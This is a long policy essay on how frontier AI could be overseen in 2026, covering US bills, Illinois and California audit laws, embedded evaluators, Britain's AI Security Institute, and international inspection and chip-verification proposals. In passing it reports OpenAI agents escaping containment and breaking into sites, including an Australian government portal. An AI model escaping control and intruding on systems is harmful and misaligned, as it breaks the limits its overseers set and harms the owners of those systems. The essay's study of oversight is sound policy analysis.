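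FRONTIER partly deals with changes after the first training run, because its definition counts computation used in "any subsequent substantial modification" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A developer that trained a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and later added 0.3 × 10²⁶ would cross the threshold. The definition does not count computation used to answer questions, although a model can often solve harder problems when it has longer to work on them.

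Congress could let the regulator update the threshold. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports FRONTIER partly because "freezing" the perfect rules in place won't work (quoted in Capitol Releases). But a regulator that can easily change its rules is less predictable, and predictability was one reason for wanting a statute. Congress would have to grant the power clearly, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. A sensible arrangement might use computation only to decide which developers must notify the regulator, since it is easy to count before training starts. Capability tests, which can't be run until a model exists, would then decide which models need approval.

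### Open and foreign models

The case for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. MONITOR, if it covers open models, could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights. FRONTIER could do so only if the Commerce Secretary acted before publication.

An American licensing requirement would not stop a laboratory in China from publishing its model's weights. Tom's Hardware cites a September report by Mozilla, which develops open-source software, estimating that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of the lead, and a 90-day review nearly three quarters. The delay could still be worthwhile if software companies spent it repairing flaws the new model had found, but it would be much harder to justify if they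 had no access to the model during that time.

A regulator could also bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model that had failed its tests. This would keep the model out of many ordinary products, but it would do less to stop attackers, who can download the model and run it on their own machines.

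## The view that independent auditors should do the checking

Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would give much of the technical work to independent organisations. Supporters of independent auditing would build the whole system around them. The government would decide what developers must achieve, and organisations it had approved would check whether they had. The idea appeals because government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and developers, who employ such people, have a reason to go easy on themselves. The Associated Press lists continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals in Congress.

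"Audit" can mean several different jobs. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework mostly reads records and interviews staff, but a developer could follow a weak framework fully and still release a dangerous model. Checking whether the safeguards work requires someone to attack the model.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their proposal, a government licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, and developers buy regulatory services from one of them. That regulator oversees the developer directly, using tools such as risk assessments, monitoring hardware and complaints procedures. The government checks that the private regulators achieve the outcomes it has set.

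Suppose a government set a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars. One private regulator might inspect the software, while another might put a recorder in every car. A carmaker would choose the regulator that was cheaper or less trouble. If the cars under one regulator exceeded the maximum rate, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence, and its customers would have to switch to another.

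Every licensed private regulator has to meet the same standard for achieving public goals, so the regulators are supposed to compete on price and convenience. This works only if the government can tell strict regulators from lax ones, because otherwise developers will choose the lax ones.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the argument, adds that private regulators could serve countries with different requirements without global coordination. It also concedes that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

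A government could not compare two private regulators of frontier AI by their results. Car crashes happen often enough to count, but a model might help someone kill thousands of people only once, or never. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The arrangements made in 2026 borrow only parts of this design. Illinois came closest to making outside checks compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The law uses the same thresholds as California and New York, and its annual audits start on 1 January 2028.

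Under the audit clause in the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the clause does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop a developer from replacing one that it found too strict.

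The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without copies would find it hard to defend a disputed finding later. According to The X Radio, lawmakers added protections for proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

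The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. In the Senate's version, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted copy. The developer must justify its redactions, but it initially decides what the state can read.

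If the audit finds failures, the auditor cannot order changes and the state cannot use the act to stop the model. The attorney general can sue over the underlying violation and seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The audit is therefore mainly useful as evidence. Illinois's attorney general will have a signed list of the developer's failures, while California's has to find them some other way.

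A developer can meet the Illinois requirements by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. A weaker federal rule therefore cannot replace the state's audits unless Congress overrides the state law.

### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. By that description, assessment is voluntary, so companies would presumably choose and pay their own assessors.

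The other bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits that the act covers. Auditors must give their client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law, and members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. The summary lists no penalty for a company that gets a bad report.

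Lawmakers weakened the independence rules before finalising them. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, but it also has a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

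California's governor says the state's standards for independent AI audits are the first in the nation, according to Richard Ramos's report for a Californian broadcaster. Illinois had already required audits, but auditors there must follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier models. California's register will open up to a year after the Illinois audits begin, too late to screen the first auditors.

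### Embedded evaluators and the December deadline

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for other developers, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, which an annual auditor would mostly miss. They might have noticed OpenAI's escaped agents in July before Hugging Face did, although OpenAI's own staff did not. But evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views. In 2009, an internal review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

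The pledges are voluntary, so each developer chooses the evaluators and decides what they can see, unless it agrees to give up that control. The most important term of any agreement with an evaluator is the right to report findings to the government or the public even if the company objects. Without that right, an unfavourable finding might reach only the managers who wanted to release the model.

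The Super Intelligence Force's deadline covers more companies. On 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA. The deadline applies only to the hiring, since four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but not to do much of an audit.

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the accord describes the auditors' job differently, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model could work as intended and still help a stranger break into a network. If the contracts use the accord's description, the auditors may never examine that danger.

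MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton has said the government must make sure the accord's commitments lead to action. But he has not announced a penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would not let developers choose their assessors. Its proposal concerns the NSA's review under Executive Order 14409, in which the agency both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and are usually managed by a university or non-profit.

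Liu names four candidates: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, although there the cloud company normally hires and pays its assessor.

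An extra assessor would add time and expense, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, buildings and staff. A bigger problem is that all four work for the Pentagon, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. A centre that told the NSA it had misjudged a model would be criticising a customer, much as a private auditor does when it criticises a developer. The Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are also federally funded research centres, would be more independent of the NSA.

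The table compares the arrangements. A dash means the sources do not cover that point.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor may see | Who gets the findings | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer; redacted copies for the state and the public | Attorney general can sue |
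| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently the client | – | Client, under AB 1405 | – |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, unless it agrees otherwise | Training and internal use, as far as the developer allows | – | No legal penalty in the pledge |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Committee of the developer's board | Committee should make sure the company fixes it; no penalty |
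| Federation's proposal | Government | Models under federal review | Security agencies | Security agencies decide |

### When the client pays the auditor

The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told a hearing on the bill that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. Financial auditing is a fair model, but American auditors became as independent as they are now only after a disaster.

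In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. It also made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job with the client, a longer break than AB 1405 requires.

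The client still pays the auditor, and the results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. KPMG staff also tried to cheat the inspectors by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and other misconduct. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission when it imposed the penalty, so he knows that auditors need close oversight.

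Credit rating is a more worrying precedent. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have generally paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could hire whichever agency offered the best rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the assignment system never came into force.

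Frontier AI auditors could face stronger pressure to please their clients than either accountants or rating agencies do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so an AI auditor that upset one could lose a large part of its market. A lax audit might also be slow to damage the auditor's reputation, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years.

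Good experimental evidence supports one remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

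Illinois could adopt much of this. It will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running SB 315, so it could collect the auditors' pay in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Repeating the auditors' work to check it would be harder than having a second inspector measure the smoke from a chimney, because two skilled, honest teams can attack the same model and find different weaknesses. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from.

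### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to significantly limit the pool of qualified auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028. That seems realistic for checking whether a developer followed its framework, but much less realistic for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

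METR, a Californian non-profit, is one of some capable outside testers. It has tested models for several leading developers and says it does not take payment for this, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But donors would have to fund many more such groups to cover every frontier model. There are also commercial testers, but they can cause incidents as well as find them, as Irregular's misconfigured test of Meta's model shows.

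The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because there is no agreed way to judge an AI auditor. Its witness, Laura Bennett, warned that a register without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Her concern is reasonable, since a registration number could make a poor auditor look official. But standards usually develop through practice, so waiting for them before requiring any audits could cause a long delay.

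The shortage also makes independence harder to protect. Many of the people best able to audit OpenAI have worked there or at a competitor, or would like to. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors would exclude some of them, but if the ban were short, auditors could use their work to seek a job with the developer they were auditing.

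## The view that governments must oversee frontier AI together

An auditor that a developer hires under Illinois law reports to the developer and gives the state a redacted version. A government in Europe or Africa would get only what the developer published, even if the country's hospitals and banks depend on the same model. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five American companies control about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI. Governments elsewhere can download and test an open-weight model, but they generally need the developer's permission to test a closed one. The European Union is the main exception, because the Commission can demand access to models on the EU market.

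Some politicians and researchers therefore want governments to write common rules and share the right to check that they are followed. Britain has pushed hardest for this. It has a well-funded testing body, but its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government created a frontier AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests models and does research but cannot regulate. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with their developers, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

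Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and how AI could undermine human control. They were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from criminals and hostile states.

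The institute is a civilian body with close links to intelligence agencies. The director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, sat on the original taskforce's advisory board. UK AISI draws on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and planned a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Britain's arrangement is roughly the reverse of the American one, in which the NSA decides which models count as covered and civilian testers have no guaranteed say.

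Parliament has had trouble finding out what the institute does. In January 2026 an MP asked which developers had let the institute test their latest models before release. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary". In July a House of Commons committee asked to meet the institute, and the committee waited until September for confirmation, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026).

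### The access dispute of 2026

In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to get both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

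That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. He said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he also pointed to the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that the institute could still study "industry-wide capability jumps". His argument was reasonable if only one developer withheld a model, since others were building models of similar ability.

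But on 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to make US systems secure first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

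The request was for a delay, and a country has good reason to fix its own systems before it shares a tool that can find security flaws in them. But a delay can leave other countries no time to test a model before its release. If American reviewers had a model for 30 days and the developer launched it on day 31, British testers would get it on the same day as the public. It is also unclear whether the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. At the launch, Anthropic said only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access.

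The White House then reversed its decision, according to press reports cited on 11 October in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan announced that month that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether the institute had Mythos 5.1, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

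Narayan defended voluntary testing in August without ruling out a law (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). In November Byrne's committee called for a law, a separate regulator that could pause risky training or forbid a release, and an international convention (Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

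### Why national rules may not be enough

A model's mistakes can harm countries that have no control over it. Australia had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, but according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, one of the sites they broke into in 2026 was an Australian government portal.

Governments face the same collective action problem as developers. A country that makes its companies wait may lose ground to one that does not, and could still be affected by an accident with the other country's model. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter from UK AISI. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). If so, strict rules in Britain would do little to protect Britons from a model built elsewhere.

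Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's aims: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should report dangers and incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement mentions no penalty for a country that ignores the compact. The former minister Darren Jones wants a binding treaty on superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

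### An inspection agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would cover only projects above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how they deployed their models. Each country would still decide what an AI is allowed to say.

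Countries declare their nuclear material and sites to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records, measure the material, and install cameras and seals. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force a country to admit inspectors. An AI agency could ask countries to declare large data centres and training runs, then send inspectors to check.

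Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of agency in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced the common standards. Members could refuse to import products that relied on an uncertified country's AI, and could stop selling that country advanced chips. International aviation works partly like this, since a country can restrict flights by airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. The agency would need far fewer inspectors than one that examined every model, but it would rely on national regulators to be honest about their own companies.

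### A shared laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would go much further. Their *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) describes one secure laboratory, run jointly by its member states, that would develop the most advanced AI. Members would forbid such work everywhere else in the world and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrower systems.

A single laboratory would end the race among its members and make cheating easier to define, because any advanced training elsewhere would break the rules. But one serious mistake or theft there would affect everyone. The American government would also have to shut down the frontier AI work of its most valuable companies.

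People often compare such a laboratory to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A laboratory for dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret, and the armed forces of its member countries would want them.

### A network of testing institutes

The least ambitious design for joint oversight already exists. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate through a network of their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members compare testing methods, and American, British and Singaporean testers ran a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download that model's weights, so the exercise did not test whether members could get access to a closed model together.

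Members could also agree to accept one another's results, so that a developer wouldn't have to put the same model through ten sets of tests. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that many were interested after the institute evaluated Mythos. A small country could get good advice this way without hiring its own experts, but it would still depend on American developers, and perhaps the White House, giving Britain access to the model.

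### An agreement on pace

A pacing agreement would limit how fast anyone could build more capable models, whereas the other designs check models or the people who build them. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for global cooperation as a third step, after embedded evaluators and coordination among companies.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, set out a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so it would in effect halt frontier training. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient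 training, because better methods would let someone build a dangerous model below the limit.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how hardware could reveal a violation. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched that record. Governments would also track who owned the chips.

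If each chip's record shows what it has been doing, inspectors could catch most large violations by checking a random sample of chips. For example, if a developer hides a forbidden run on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to government talks on AI in November 2023, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice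 premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. They had held a first session before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House also said that both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

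| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for "SI incidents" | A two-way channel for "AI incidents" |
| Wider aim | Trump wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" | Xi wanted AI "always under human control"; the foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role |

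The quotations from Trump and Xi come from Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the foreign ministry's position from Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government mentions inspections or limits on training in these statements.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other. Veja reported on 19 November that the two governments had not yet settled the details. Officials also cannot report an incident until developers have noticed it, which would have delayed any warning about the Hugging Face attack.

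On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a "major" operation or explain how either side could check that a human had made the decision.

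### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Inspectors can only sample the chips they know about. A chip of the kind developers used in 2024 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A government that hid 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Hiding that many chips and their power supply would be difficult but not impossible, and newer chips would reach that total faster.

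Much of the monitoring technology does not exist yet. In a 2025 study of verification, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought the methods could eventually work well together, but warned that developers had not built or properly tested many of them.

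China would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over fears that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had a back door. Since then China has been trying to replace American chips with its own, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200s it was allowed to buy. Verification would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as American ones.

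Chip monitoring is good at detecting large training runs but much worse at detecting dangerous uses of a finished model, which need far less computing power than training. The inspection agency and the testing network would have to deal with those uses, and neither could recall a stolen copy of a model.

The history of arms control suggests that weak verification is a serious problem. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped launch it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards. IAEA inspectors in Iraq missed a secret nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider access in countries that accepted a stricter agreement.

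### Whether intelligence agencies would help

Intelligence agencies are the most likely to find an undeclared data centre. A very large one uses as much electricity as a city and gives off a lot of heat, which satellites can detect. Customs records and informants might reveal where AI chips went. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance with their 1972 arms agreements, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1993 American satellite pictures helped the IAEA challenge North Korea's account of its nuclear programme.

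The same agencies can ruin an inspection system by using it to spy. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies. Inspectors in an AI data centre could learn about customers, military projects and the model itself, so China and the United States would probably each suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

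Agencies might also demand exemptions for their own computers. The EU AI Act already excludes systems used only for defence or national security. A similar exclusion in a pacing agreement would let a government move a forbidden training run into a classified building. And an agency that uses unknown software flaws for spying has a reason not to tell other countries about the flaws a model finds, because those countries would fix them.

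The request to keep models from Britain came from a White House office, and there is no public evidence that the NSA was behind it. Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946. If even British testers had to wait, testers from less trusted countries would probably fare worse.

### Why a leading state would join

The United States has more to lose from joint oversight than most countries, because its companies lead in AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that his government opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja. Days earlier, his administration had tightened controls on chips for China (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). For the US government, slowing China alone is more attractive than slowing both countries.

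An agreement to pause could suit the United States because it would preserve the American lead, and China might refuse for the same reason. But China might value a pause if it feared that American companies were about to build something it could not match. The appeal to the United States depends partly on how secure its lead is. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, American officials cannot expect to keep dangerous abilities out of other hands for long by acting alone.

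The two governments do share some interests. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and non-state groups getting cyber or biological weapons. Each country would be safer if the other prevented these, even if neither trusted the other's intentions.

Trager's trade restrictions would give reluctant countries another reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered, and eventually every country joined. Smaller countries have some bargaining power in AI too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and no large developer would want to lose the European market. But these countries depend on the United States for much of their defence and computing power, so using their bargaining power against it would be a considerable risk.

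A promise to cooperate later may not be enough. In June 1946, the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto. A country behind in AI could similarly worry about letting inspectors in while the leader kept its most capable models.

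UK AISI is due to publish proposed international safety standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump, the host, will have to decide whether to treat them as the kind of regulation he has promised to stop.

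## Why legislation has come later than the technology

Congress has discussed AI safeguards since 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not enacted a law on frontier models. Some people think no legislature could have kept up with the technology, while others blame politics. The reason for the delay affects who should be in charge. If lawmaking is inherently too slow, a regulator created by statute would always be enforcing outdated rules, and there is a better case for leaving decisions to companies, agencies or auditors who can adapt. If politics caused the delay, Congress could still replace Washington's informal system with a workable law.

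### Whether lawmaking is too slow by nature

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislatures may be structurally unable to catch up, because the conditions they write rules for have changed by the time the rules take effect.

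The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 1,929 days later. METR, a Californian testing group, tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In its January 2026 figures, this length has doubled about every 196 days on average since 2019. At that rate, it would grow roughly 900-fold in 1,929 days. If the best model could do one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the Act, the best model when enforcement began would be able to do 15-hour tasks.

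The 900-fold figure is only an illustration, because it applies an average growth rate to the dates of one law and doesn't compare two models that METR tested on those dates. A doubling time of 212 days would instead give about 550-fold growth. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and its tests are unreliable for the longest tasks. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do.

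Lawmaking also took up only part of the five years. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, after 1,198 days. Lawmakers chose to give developers of new models another year before the duties applied, and the Commission a further year before it could enforce them. Those two years account for 3.7 doublings, or about 13-fold growth. The technology did overtake the Commission's first draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators added some before the Act was final.

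Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to design the framework, less than a third of the doubling period, and they met the deadline. Their job was easier than the EU's because no legislature had to vote and the framework is not binding. The table compares both with other measures.

| Measure | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 months, plus 24 before enforcement against general-purpose models |
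| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | Issued July 2023 | 3 months |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Passed August 2024; governor vetoed it | Under 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | Under 9 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | About 9 months |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | November 2025 | In force July 2026 | About 8 months |
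| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Finished August 2026 | 2 months |

California and New York each passed a frontier AI bill within a year, so elected legislatures can act fairly quickly. The two states had an advantage over the EU because Democrats controlled both state governments, whereas an EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. The EU's AI Act is also much broader, with rules that cover medical devices and hiring software.

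*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, found that most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent disputed the claim that regulation always lags, calling it "an old argument and not universally true". The state laws support this objection, though a law that passes quickly can still become outdated soon afterwards.

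### Too little knowledge to write a rule

Lawmakers may also hesitate because they don't know which harms to prevent. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an old problem called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control while its effects are still uncertain. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

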